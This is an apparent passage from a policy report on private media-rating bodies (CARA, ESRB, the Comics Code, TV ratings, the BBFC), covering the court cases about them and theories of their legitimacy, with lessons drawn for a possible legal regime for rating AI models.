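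According to the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2016), a California judge held that a school rule based on R ratings violated the state's constitution. The teachers wanted to show films such as *Das Boot* and *The Breakfast Club*. The judge pointed out that the MPA does not rate educational content.

Minnesota tried to enforce private ratings again in 2006, this time for video games. A child under 17 who bought or rented a game that the ESRB had rated M or Adults Only faced a fine of up to $25. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because it let a private body decide which games to restrict. The appeals court upheld the result in 2008 on broader free-speech grounds, finding that the state had not proved that violent games harm children.

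California avoided the delegation problem by writing its own definition of a violent game. Its 2005 law banned the sale or rental of such games to anyone under 18, required a large "18" on the box and set fines of up to $1,000. The federal appeals court struck down the sales ban, and it also rejected the label because, without the ban, the label would have given buyers false information.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech and that states may not restrict children's access to violent material in the way *Ginsberg* lets them restrict access to sexual material. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on behaviour. Two of the seven justices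 would have struck the law down only because its definition of a violent game was too vague.

Scalia also cited the ESRB's ratings and the FTC's finding that most shops enforced them. He reasoned that the private system already helped concerned parents, so the law would have filled only a modest gap, which could hardly justify restricting speech. The ESRB's success had made a state law harder to defend, a kind of legal force it had never asked for. But *Brown* did not decide whether a state may enforce private ratings, since California's law did not use them.

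### Suing the rater

Antitrust law is an obvious way to challenge a rating body run by competitors and their main customers. Tropic Film, which made *Tropic of Cancer*, sued both the MPA and its own distributor, Paramount, after the film received an X in 1970. A federal judge in New York refused an injunction because the company had not shown that the rating system was likely to be an unreasonable restraint of trade. The decision was preliminary and based on limited evidence, so it left the system open to later antitrust claims.

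The Supreme Court had allowed a stronger case to proceed in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a gas burner, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. A cinema that decides on its own to avoid NC-17 films is in a safer legal position than cinemas that agree with each other to avoid them.

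In 1990, Miramax asked a New York state court to overturn CARA's X rating for Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* as arbitrary. It compared the film's sex scenes with those in several R-rated films. Justice Charles Ramos dismissed the case because Miramax had not proved that the raters treated its film unfairly. He also suspected that the company had sued partly for publicity.

Ramos nevertheless wrote that the industry had designed the rating categories to create "an illusion of concern for children" while it marketed violent films. He objected that the raters had no training in child development, that they tolerated violence more than sex, and that producers cut films meant for adults to suit a standard based on children. He warned that a plaintiff with a better case might win if the MPA did not deal with these problems. The MPA announced NC-17 about two months later, but it still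 does not use child psychologists to decide ratings.

In 2016 Timothy Forsyth sued the MPA, the large studios and the theatre owners' association for negligence, misrepresentation, false advertising and other wrongs, according to Fordham IPLJ (2016), a law journal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that he had bought his children, aged 12 and 13, tickets to PG-13 films that showed smoking. He claimed that smoking in films for young audiences turned 200,000 children a year into smokers, and he wanted such films rated R.

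California law lets a court dismiss a weak lawsuit early if it targets speech on a public issue. Seeborg (2016) used that law to strike the complaint in *Forsyth v. Motion Picture Association of America*. Forsyth had argued that ratings were commercial speech, which gets less protection, but the court treated them as opinions, according to Smokefree Media's *Court rules MPAA can rate films with smoking for kids* (2016). Seeborg also rejected the idea that a PG-13 promises a film is suitable for children. In a passage quoted by KFYO, he wrote that the ratings "plainly make no such representations", because PG and PG-13 are warnings.

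The evidence on smoking was not at issue, so the ruling did not reject it. Forsyth's supporters could therefore say that the court had let CARA ignore a danger to children. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Federal Judge SLAPPs Down Lawsuit Demanding R Rating for All Movies* (2016) welcomed the result and pointed out that many children watch R films anyway.

Online companies that apply their own labels have similar protection. YouTube marked several dozen videos by Prager University, a conservative video producer, as unsuitable for its Restricted Mode, which hides mature content. Prager sued, claiming false advertising and a violation of its free-speech rights. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims, rejecting the free-speech claim because YouTube, despite its size, is not a government body.

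Raters who make more definite claims are easier to sue. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because the seal implied that somebody had checked the shoes. A statement that an AI model "passed our test for help with bioweapons" would probably be closer to that seal than to a PG-13 rating, because it makes a more definite claim.

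### What this means for a law on AI ratings

The film and games cases offer some guidance for a legislature that wanted to give a private body's AI ratings legal effect, although none of them concerned AI. The table shows how much of that guidance rests on existing rulings.

| Legal effect | Likely result | What is settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bad rating from a private body makes release illegal | Very vulnerable, especially if nobody public can overrule the rating | Lower courts have rejected similar laws for films and games; the extension to AI is an inference |
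| A private body tests, but an agency sets the standard and makes the final decision | Probably a valid delegation under federal law | The Supreme Court has accepted this division of work; any free-speech objection is open |
| Public offices may buy only rated models | Probably lawful | An inference from *Borger*, which concerned a school |
| Developers must print a private rating on their products | Uncertain | The state can more easily require plain facts than disputed opinions; no film case decides this |

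The rule on delegation also applies outside speech cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let most coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In June 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates what carriers should pay, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. An industry-run AI rater could therefore do much of the assessment, but an agency would need real power to reject its conclusions. Some state constitutions have stricter rules on delegation.

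It is harder to predict how courts would apply free speech law to AI ratings. Courts were suspicious of the Kenosha and Pennsylvania laws because films are protected expression. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A court would probably worry less about censorship if a law restricted a model because it could break into computer networks than if the law restricted it for giving offensive answers, though this is an inference that a developer would certainly contest.

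*Engdahl* and *Specter* also suggest how to draft such a law. The statute should contain the standard that decides the outcome, and the rater should publish how it applies that standard. A developer should be able to get a prompt public decision, and the government should have to justify any ban. The law would be safer if it adopted a fixed version of the rater's criteria, because automatically adopting future changes would let a private body rewrite the law. It should also cover unrated models. Otherwise a developer could escape the law by refusing to have its model rated, as a Pennsylvania cinema could by showing only unrated films.

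Giving a rating legal effect could make the rater easier to sue. CARA won *Forsyth* as a private body giving an opinion that nobody was legally required to follow. If an AI rater's decision determined whether a company could release its product, the company could argue that the rater was exercising government power and owed it a fair hearing. No film case settles whether that argument would succeed, because courts blocked the laws that would have raised the question.

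## How did private rating bodies fare in comics, video games and television?

Film was one of several American industries that set up their own raters to keep politicians from doing the rating. Comic-book publishers adopted a code with a seal, games companies paid for a board of trained raters, and television networks agreed to rate their own programmes. In Britain, by contrast, a private board can only advise local councils about cinema films but can ban a film on video.

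| Body | Threat behind it | Who pays | Who judges | Who enforces | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comics Code Authority (1954) | Senate hearings, local sales bans | Publishers | The Authority's reviewers | Wholesale distributors | Defunct since 2011 |
| Entertainment Software Rating Board, ESRB (1994) | Senate hearings, a bill for federal ratings | Publishers; free for most digital games | Trained raters, or software that scores a questionnaire | Console makers, shops, app stores | Active |
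| TV Parental Guidelines (1997) | A law allowing a federal agency to write ratings | Networks | The networks themselves | Nobody but parents | Active, under federal review |
| British Board of Film Classification, BBFC (1912) | Councils' power over cinemas | Distributors | The board's own examiners | Councils for cinemas, criminal law for video | Active |

### The Comics Code

In the spring of 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the subject. William Gaines, who published horror comics under the name EC, told the senators that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. Several states and cities were already restricting sales. The publishers had tried their own code in 1948, but most of them did not take part and nobody enforced it.

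That autumn they founded a new association and hired a New York magistrate, Charles Murphy, to run its Comics Code Authority. Reviewers read each comic before it went to the printer and ordered changes. If the comic then met the code, the publisher could print a seal on the cover. The code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, prohibited vampires and werewolves, and required good to defeat evil in every story. The seal was a certification, like the Production Code's, with no separate category for adult readers, so a comic written for adults could not earn it.

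No law required the seal, but many of the wholesale distributors that supplied newsstands would not carry a comic without it. When King Features, a newspaper syndicate, started a line of comics in 1966, several distributors refused the first issues because they had no seal. King then got one. Gaines had already dropped his horror and crime titles. In one of Gaines's last disputes with the Authority, Murphy objected to a science-fiction story because its hero was a Black astronaut, which no rule forbade. Gaines printed the story anyway, but soon gave up comic books. *Mad* survived because he had turned it into a magazine, which the code did not cover.

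The number of comic-book titles fell by more than half in about two years, though television was also drawing children away. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined the scheme, and distributors carried its Disney comics without the seal because parents trusted the company. Distributors evidently wanted to avoid complaints, and the seal was the easiest way for publishers with worse reputations than Dell's to reassure them.

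The Comics Code Authority began to lose influence in 1971. At the request of a federal department, Marvel wrote a *Spider-Man* story warning against drugs. The Authority refused it a seal because the code did not allow drugs in a story at all. Marvel published the three issues without the seal, they sold well, and the Authority relaxed the rule.

A change in how comics were sold did more lasting damage. In the 1970s a dealer named Phil Seuling began supplying specialist comic shops without going through the newsstand distributors. These shops served older readers and did not need a seal to reassure parents, so a publisher could make money from a comic that no newsstand would take. In 2001 the Authority refused to approve an issue of *X-Force*, and Marvel left and began rating its own comics. DC and Archie, the last important members, left in January 2011. Later that year the Comic Book Legal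 Defense Fund, which fights censorship of comics, took over the rights to the seal.

### Video games and the ESRB

Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games in December 1993. Their main examples were *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter can rip out the loser's heart, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. A 1994 bill would have created a federal commission to oversee game ratings if the industry did not produce its own. The console maker Sega already rated its games, but Nintendo would not use a competitor's system. The publishers' trade association therefore set up the ESRB, which began work in September 1994.

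To get an ESRB rating for a game sold on disc, the publisher pays a fee, fills in a detailed questionnaire and sends footage that must include the most extreme content. At least three trained raters with no ties to the games industry watch the footage and recommend a category, such as T for teenagers, M for ages 17 and up or AO for adults only. The publisher can accept the rating, change the game or appeal. CARA's raters watch the whole film, but the ESRB's raters do not normally play the game, which might take 50 hours to finish. They rely on the publisher to show them the most extreme content.

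The ESRB also tests some games after release. A publisher that hid content from the board may have to relabel or recall the game, and fines can reach $1 million in the most serious cases.

The best-known correction began with a Dutch programmer rather than one of these tests. In 2005 he released a modification that unlocked an interactive sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The developers had disabled the scene but left its code on the disc, and nobody had told the ESRB. The board changed the rating from M to AO, large shops stopped selling the game, and its publisher, Take-Two, had to produce a version without the scene. The ESRB then made publishers disclose locked content too. A year later it moved *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from T to M, partly because the game was bloodier than it had appeared in the footage.

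These penalties work because the companies that control access to players support the ESRB. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft require a rating for games on their consoles and have long refused AO games, and most large shops have done the same. An AO rating therefore hurts a console game even more than an NC-17 hurts a film. Shops also became much stricter about selling M-rated games to children, and the Supreme Court cited this record in *Brown*. The ESRB has much less influence over PC games because Steam, the largest shop for them, does not require ESRB ratings.

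### A questionnaire for digital stores

Raters could not watch footage of every game once anyone could upload one to a phone store. In 2013 the ESRB and rating authorities from other countries formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). A developer answers one free online questionnaire, and software immediately turns the answers into a rating for each region. Each authority sets its own formula, so the same answers can produce a higher age rating in one country than in another. Google Play, the Microsoft Store and the console makers' online shops use the system, and Google Play also applies it to other apps, including AI chatbots. The authorities' staff later check popular products and review complaints, and can have the stores correct a rating.

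The system depends on honest and competent answers, and loot boxes have tested it. A loot box is a bundle of virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. In 2017 the ESRB said that loot boxes were not gambling, because the player always receives something. After a senator complained, it introduced an "In-Game Purchases" label in 2018, and in 2020 it added the words "Includes Random Items" for games with loot boxes or similar features. The label warns parents but does not raise the age category. Germany's games board, by contrast, has been able to give a game a higher age rating for such features since 2023.

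Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, checked 100 popular Google Play games known to contain loot boxes and reported in 2023 that 71 lacked IARC's label for them. Some of the 71 may have been exempt, because IARC introduced the label only in 2022 and did not apply it to games it had already rated. But whether a game sells random items is a simple factual question, and a parent who relied on the label would have missed most of the games Xiao checked.

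The ESRB rates what the publisher put in a game and does not try to predict what will happen in online play. It uses a notice to tell parents that it has not rated online interactions, and a "Users Interact" label to warn that players can talk to each other or share material. A child playing a game rated E (for everyone) can therefore hear language from strangers that would earn the game an M (for mature) if the publisher had written it.

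### American television

Television faced a milder threat. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the industry a year to produce ratings acceptable to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting. If the industry failed, the FCC could write its own system, but the legislators who negotiated the Act's final text did not intend the FCC to make anyone use it. The broadcasters, cable companies and film studios introduced the TV Parental Guidelines in 1997, and the FCC approved them in March 1998.

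The same law required manufacturers to build a blocking device, the V-chip, into television sets. The chip reads a code sent with the programme and compares it with the limits parents have set, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*. The code contains an age category, from TV-Y for all children to TV-MA for adults, and letters such as V for violence and S for sexual situations. The industry added the letters after critics said that age categories alone gave parents too little information. NBC refused to use the letters for several years, and nobody had the power to make it use them.

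Television networks rate their own programmes. The three trade bodies behind the system, the Motion Picture Association, the National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, say in their *Joint Comments* (2026) to the FCC that a company's standards staff follow a programme from concept to final cut and then rate each episode. Networks do not rate news or sport. A Monitoring Board handles complaints, and its chair rotates among the heads of the three bodies. Up to 18 of its 24 seats go to industry members and five to public-interest groups. The board does not watch programmes before broadcast, and programmes reach viewers without going through a cinema or shop.

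The early evidence on accuracy came mainly from Dale Kunkel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). His team studied more than 1,000 hours of programmes on 11 channels, counting scenes and judging the intensity and context of each. According to UCSB, 92% of the shows with sexual behaviour had no S label. *Deciphering the V-chip* (2002) adds that most of the violence in children's programmes lacked the label for fantasy violence. But Kunkel (2001) told a Senate committee that networks were applying the age categories accurately. A parent who blocked everything above TV-PG would therefore have got roughly what they expected, but blocking only programmes with an S label would have missed most shows with sexual behaviour.

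*Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016) is less favourable to the age categories. The researchers timed the violence, sex, drinking and smoking in 323 episodes of 17 shows. Violence appeared in 70% of episodes and was about as common in the categories for young children as in those for adults. Drinking and smoking were as common in TV-14 shows as in TV-MA ones. Only sex and gory violence rose steadily with the age category.

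The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Timing the violence gives a cartoon fight and a stabbing the same score if they last equally long, whereas Kunkel's coders looked at how strong each scene was. The categories seem to separate gore from milder violence, which is probably what most parents expect of them. The results for drinking and smoking are harder to defend. Also, 17 shows are a small sample of American television.

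### The FCC's 2019 review

In February 2019 Congress gave the FCC 90 days to report on whether the ratings were accurate and whether the Monitoring Board could deal with public concerns. The FCC's staff said they could not reach a definite conclusion on accuracy in that time, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate*. They were more critical of the board, which they found was not open enough to the public. It had lacked a working telephone number for complaints. Their report discussed a dating show with naked contestants that was rated suitable for 14-year-olds, and a *Muppets* series with sexual innuendo that was rated TV-PG, according to The Washington Times (2019).

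The staff suggested random checks of ratings, an annual public meeting and published information about complaints. Tim Winter of the Parents Television Council, who had also objected to the rating of *Bully*, welcomed the criticism but thought it pointless to rely on the industry that had caused the problem to fix it.

The industry did make some of them. The TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board (2020) announced that it had restored the telephone line and tested a way of checking ratings across networks. Since 2020 four groups, each with a member from a public-interest organisation, have checked randomly chosen programmes every quarter. According to the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, these checks lead to about two changes of rating or label a year, which they take as a sign of consistency. But they do not say how many programmes the groups check,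 so readers cannot work out what share of ratings or labels were changed. The checks also test whether a rating fits the industry's usual practice, so they would miss an error that every network made.

Parents seem fairly content with the television ratings. In a 2024 survey for the board, 83% of parents said they used the ratings and 40% said they used a V-chip or the controls on their cable or satellite service. The public sends very few complaints. An FCC notice (2026) puts the number of relevant letters and messages in 2025 at 11 on one page and 12 on another. The industry treats the low number as evidence of satisfaction, but it may also mean that few people have heard of the board.

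The FCC reopened its inquiry in the same April 2026 notice, asking whether the board should include more faith-based groups and whether programmes for young children should carry a warning if they deal with gender identity. In June, 68 House Democrats replied that the agency has no authority over the ratings (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems `Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to `Censor’ Transgender Content*). The trade bodies agree, arguing that the FCC's power to set up ratings lapsed when it approved theirs in 1998. In July, 47 members of Congress asked for the labels (Winslow, 2026, *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in September that he was "deeply concerned" by the Democrats' position (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*). The agency does not appear to have made a decision by early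 December.

Whatever the FCC decides, its 1998 approval did not settle the matter for good. A later government with different views about what parents need to know can still put pressure on a voluntary system that an earlier one approved.

### The British board

British film companies founded the BBFC in 1912 for much the same reason that American studios adopted ratings in 1968. A 1909 law meant to prevent fires let local councils license cinemas, and councils began using that power to control what cinemas showed. The companies wanted one national judgement instead of hundreds of local ones. Distributors pay the board a fee based largely on running time, and its full-time examiners watch the film.

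Councils found the board useful and began to make its approval a condition of a cinema's licence. In 1921 a court ruled that a council could not hand over its power in this way. In 1924 another court accepted a similar condition because the council had kept the right to overrule the board. Roughly the same arrangement holds today, and councils nearly always follow the BBFC's advisory cinema ratings.

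British councils sometimes depart from the BBFC's ratings. Westminster council banned David Cronenberg's *Crash* from London's West End in the 1990s, although the BBFC had passed it for adults. In 2002 a few councils let younger children see *Spider-Man*, which the BBFC had restricted to those aged 12 and over. Later that year the BBFC introduced the 12A rating, which it had already been testing, to admit under-12s with an adult. Councils can therefore make a rating stricter or milder, whereas an appeal to CARA can only make it milder.

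Video is different because a private board issues what amounts to a licence, and a refusal is a ban. Parliament passed the Video Recordings Act in 1984 after newspapers campaigned against violent films on cassette, which they called "video nasties". The Act made it a crime to supply most videos without a classification, or to supply one to a customer below the age on the label. The government chose the BBFC to classify them. Distributors can appeal its decisions to a separate committee.

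The violent game *Manhunt 2* went through both the American and the British systems in 2007. The ESRB rated it AO, so Sony and Nintendo would not allow it on their consoles. Take-Two edited it, got an M and had it in American shops by the end of October. The BBFC, which then classified the most violent games, refused both the original and an edited version. Take-Two won an appeal, the BBFC challenged that decision in the High Court, and the edited game finally got an 18 certificate in March 2008. (Another private body took over the classification of games in 2012.)

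For a few months the American console makers had blocked the game as effectively as British law did. But their block applied only to consoles, while the British refusal of the uncut version applied to every shop in the country. In 2009 the uncut version went on sale in the United States as a download for personal computers, with its AO rating.

In 2009 the British government discovered that the Video Recordings Act had never been enforceable, because ministers had failed to notify the European Commission of it in 1984. Nobody could be prosecuted under the Act until Parliament passed it again in January 2010. The video trade urged its members to carry on as before, and there was no obvious rush of unclassified films. But the gap lasted only five months and a new law was on the way, so this doesn't show that the trade would have behaved as well without a law.

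### Gatekeepers, self-rating and checks after release

The Comics Code lost its power much as the Hollywood Production Code had, because producers found a way to reach the public without a seal. The ESRB has kept its influence on consoles, where a few companies decide what runs on their machines, but has little on PCs, where no company has that control. A private rater seems to be about as strong as the gatekeepers that require its ratings. Four bodies are too few to prove this, and political pressure also changed over the same years. But politics can't easily explain the contrast between consoles and PCs, since it exists within one industry at one time.

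Strong gatekeeping does not make a rating body's judgements better. The Comics Code Authority had more power over comics than the ESRB has ever had over video games, and it used that power to object to a Black astronaut in a comic.

Self-rating can mean that a company chooses its own category, as television networks do, or that it answers questions and someone else's formula determines the category, as with IARC. The second method leaves less room for favourable judgement, because a company has to give a false answer to get a lower age rating. Companies can still answer wrongly, as the missing loot-box labels suggest. Networks may have a commercial reason to leave off a V or an S, since some advertisers avoid programmes with those labels, but Kunkel's figures can't show whether the omissions were deliberate.

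Using independent raters does not fully solve the problem either. In *A validity test of movie, television, and video game ratings*, parents agreed with all three industries' ratings of what was unsuitable for children. They disagreed much more about what was suitable for adolescents, even with CARA and the ESRB, which use outside raters, unlike the television networks.

Checks after release matter most when the rater has not seen the whole product. The ESRB's check on *San Andreas* worked because an outsider could take the game apart, the board could change the rating, and shops acted on the change within days. The television board's spot checks carry no comparable penalty. A network that gets a rating wrong is asked to correct it, but by then children have usually seen the programme.

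## What makes a private rating body legitimate?

American television networks rate their own programmes, and the large film studios belong to the association that rates their films. Parents elected neither the networks nor the association, and someone who dislikes a rating can fairly ask why anyone should accept it. Political scientists ask the same question about governments when they study legitimacy, and some of their answers also apply to private bodies.

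### Input, throughput and output

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) used Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people" to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Government by the people has "input" legitimacy because its rules come from what citizens say they want, while government for the people has "output" legitimacy because its rules serve the common interest and solve problems people could not solve on their own.

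Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. A process passes this test if decision-makers must answer for their decisions, the public can see how they decide, and outside groups can take part.

Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue that a good procedure can't make up for bad results or for shutting people out, but a bad one can cast doubt on everything else. If raters took bribes, parents would have reason to distrust even the correct ratings.

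Scharpf sought arguments strong enough to create a moral duty to obey the state. Nobody has a moral duty to obey a film rating, so CARA needs less justification than a censor board. It still needs some, because cinemas turn teenagers away and distributors recut films because of its decisions.

### Authority that comes from the market

Scharpf thought that private associations have little power to govern their members. They depend on voluntary compliance, or work "in the shadow of the state" and fall back on its laws. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore described another source of power, the supply chain. His main case was forestry, where private schemes certify well-managed forests. If a large shop stocks only certified timber, every sawmill in its supply chain has a reason to get certified. Cinemas that prefer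 rated films similarly give producers a reason to have their films rated by CARA.

Cashore distinguished three kinds of reasons people accept a private scheme: it serves their interests (pragmatic), it seems right (moral), or they take it for granted (cognitive). In 1968 cinemas had a pragmatic reason to accept film ratings, because they feared prosecution, and churches had a moral one. Parents today, who grew up with PG and R, probably take them for granted.

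Non-state certification schemes usually have trouble growing. According to Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, the first firms to join already meet most of the standard, or campaigners have shamed them into joining. Complying would cost other firms more, so they stay out until the scheme relaxes its standard. If it doesn't, they may set up a rival with a weaker standard, as happened in forestry.

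CARA avoided this problem because the major studios all joined at the start. Joining was also easy, since every film fits some category and no studio had to change a film to take part. A certification scheme with a pass mark could not have offered those terms. The pressure to relax the standard was instead at the borders between categories, especially between PG-13 and R.

### Do parents and filmmakers have a say?

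CARA's best claim to input legitimacy is that its raters are parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and that studios and cinemas take no part in the first decision. Jack Valenti wanted it that way, saying "I don't want social scientists" (quoted in Piepenburg, 2018, *Not Yet Rated*). Piepenburg objects that CARA does not try to recruit teachers or experts in child development. Her objection is about output legitimacy. Ordinary parents are probably better than experts at judging what other parents would think, but worse at judging what harms a child.

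But CARA's chair, not parents, chooses these raters. The head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA) appoints the chair with the agreement of the theatre owners' president. Any member of the public may propose a change to the rules, but according to the MPA's text, the same two people decide whether to adopt it. Most parents can influence the system only by writing to CARA or answering its surveys.

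Independent filmmakers distrusted the film industry's self-regulation before CARA existed. In 1946 Mary Pickford, a co-owner of United Artists, complained that the Production Code's administrators favoured the five biggest studios. Independents now have places on the appeals board, but as Piepenburg points out, the two trade bodies must approve each company, and a company that rejects CARA's ratings can't take part.

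Only one person from each company may vote on an appeal. With the seven studios that belonged to the Motion Picture Association in April 2026 and every other place filled, the appeals board would have 26 votes:

| Group | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Cinema companies and their association | 9 |
| Studios and their association | 8 |
| Independents and their association | 5 |
| Outside organisations | 4 |

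In practice far fewer people attend, and the quorum rule requires representatives of studios and cinemas but nobody from outside the two industries. It isn't obvious whether this majority favors lenient ratings, because a cinema can sell more tickets to a PG-13 film than to an R, but a studio gains little by helping a rival's film. The stronger objection is that parents, for whom the system exists, have almost no say in the only body that can overrule the raters.

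### Secrecy, and a film about it

CARA doesn't name its ordinary raters or publish their ballots. For his documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), Kirby Dick hired a private investigator, who identified the raters by watching them come and go from their office. Several had only grown-up children, although the association had described its raters as parents of school-age children. Dick also named members of the appeals board, most of whom worked for studios, distributors or cinema chains.

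He then submitted the documentary to CARA, which gave it an NC-17 for its sexual content. The film included clips from other films that the raters had objected to. Dick appealed and lost, and his distributor released the documentary unrated.

In January 2007, a year after the film's premiere, the MPAA announced that it would publish its rules, name the senior raters, make raters leave once their children had grown up, let producers cite other films at appeals, and add people from outside the industry to the appeals board. These changes match Dick's complaints so closely that the film probably prompted at least some of them. But ordinary raters stayed anonymous, ballots stayed secret, and the industry kept its majority on the appeals board.

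The current rules bar the press from appeal hearings, forbid members to discuss the hearings afterwards, and do not require the appeals board to give reasons for its decisions. CARA's chair, who defends the ratings at appeals, also helps to train the people who decide those appeals, a role that a court would not give to one side's lawyer.

Protecting raters from pressure justifies hiding their names but not their votes. CARA could publish the vote count and the raters' reasons without naming anyone, so parents would know whether a PG-13 rating was unanimous or decided by three votes to two. At present the public gets the descriptor, which gives a real reason for the rating but is only a few words long.

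CARA's income also comes from the companies whose films it rates. Piepenburg calls it "almost laughable" to expect a trade association to ignore its members' profits when it rates their films. A single fee gives CARA little reason to favor a producer, because the fee depends on the film's cost, not its rating, and the producer has no other rater to go to. Her point is stronger for the studios as a group, since their association appoints CARA's chair. The studios get milder ratings than independents for similar content, though their greater experience may explain the difference.

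### What the parent surveys can show

The MPA's main evidence for output legitimacy is that parents find the ratings useful. CARA's *Usefulness of Movie Ratings and Descriptors* (2015) reports surveys that CARA commissioned from the polling firm ORC International. The share of parents who called the ratings very or fairly useful rose from 46% in 1969 to 75% in 2015.

Most of that rise came from parents hearing about the system. The last column of the table leaves out those who had not.

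| Year | Had not heard of the ratings | Found them useful, all parents | Found them useful, among those who had heard of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | 39% | 46% | 75% |
| 1980 | 11% | 61% | 69% |
| 1990 | 3% | 75% | 77% |
| 2004 | 2% | 82% | 84% |
| 2015 | 3% | 75% | 77% |

Among parents who knew the ratings, approval was almost as high in the first full year as it was 46 years later. That is a good result for a new system, and it suggests that decades of criticism did little to reduce approval. CARA therefore can't cite the whole rise as proof that its ratings improved.

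CARA commissioned newer surveys from another firm, PSB Insights. In the Motion Picture Association's *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023), 91% of parents found the ratings helpful and 84% thought they were accurate. In the November 2025 survey, the figures were 91% and 83%. These are higher than ORC's 75%, but ORC asked parents how useful the ratings were, while PSB asked whether they agreed that "the Ratings are helpful". People tend to agree with survey statements. PSB also left out families that had not watched a film in the past six months.

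The organisation being assessed paid for all of these surveys and chose the questions. The results may still be accurate, and the Motion Picture Association did publish some unflattering ones. In 2025, only 60% of parents thought the ratings did a good job of telling them about smoking, compared with 77% for violence.

Parents' satisfaction is good evidence that a body meant to inform parents is doing its job, but weaker evidence that children are better off. Piepenburg cites a test of six rating systems in which only the film association's system attracted children to the restricted content. A rating can help parents who enforce it while making the film more appealing to children whose parents don't.

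### When does self-regulation work?

The chemical industry provides a much larger test of whether companies keep promises they make to each other. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded by requiring its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety, pollution and dealing with the public.

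*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three ways an industry self-regulation programme can fail. Firms outside it may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The worst polluters may be the keenest to join, because they have the most to gain from a better reputation (adverse selection). A firm that has joined may stop trying if nobody checks (moral hazard).

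King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic releases that factories must file with the federal government, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each factory's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them compare members of the association with other chemical firms, before and after the programme began.

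Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The study can't show what members would have done without the programme, and public pressure may have pushed the whole industry to improve. But if the programme had worked as advertised, members should have improved faster than non-members.

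The association's spokesman responded in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme, with outside verification. King later said that the research had helped reform Responsible Care. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes are backed by a threat from government or campaigners, and often use third parties to check compliance.

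Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known argument about that threat in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence only if a company refuses to cooperate. Companies respond to the gentle measures because they know that harsh ones are available. Similarly, a government can leave an industry to regulate itself if it can credibly step in when that fails. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have a seat and full information, so that regulators and companies could not settle matters between themselves. Cunningham (1994) studied Responsible Care in *Policing Pollution* and also favoured a three-way approach over self-regulation alone.

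Film ratings began under a credible threat of local age-classification laws, but that threat is much weaker now that courts have blocked many similar laws. Most parents still seem content with CARA's ratings, although Ayres and Braithwaite's argument would predict that CARA grew careless as the threat weakened. The most likely explanation is that cinemas replaced the state as the source of pressure on CARA. Cinemas can refuse a film immediately, without a new law, whereas Responsible Care's members sold to customers who mostly had no comparable rule for refusing products.

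### Shopping for a lenient rater

A seller who can choose between raters can get round all of this. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analysed that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. An earlier version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes a game in three stages. First, the seller picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic to sellers than others. The certifier then studies the product and either endorses it or doesn't. Finally, the buyers decide whether to buy.

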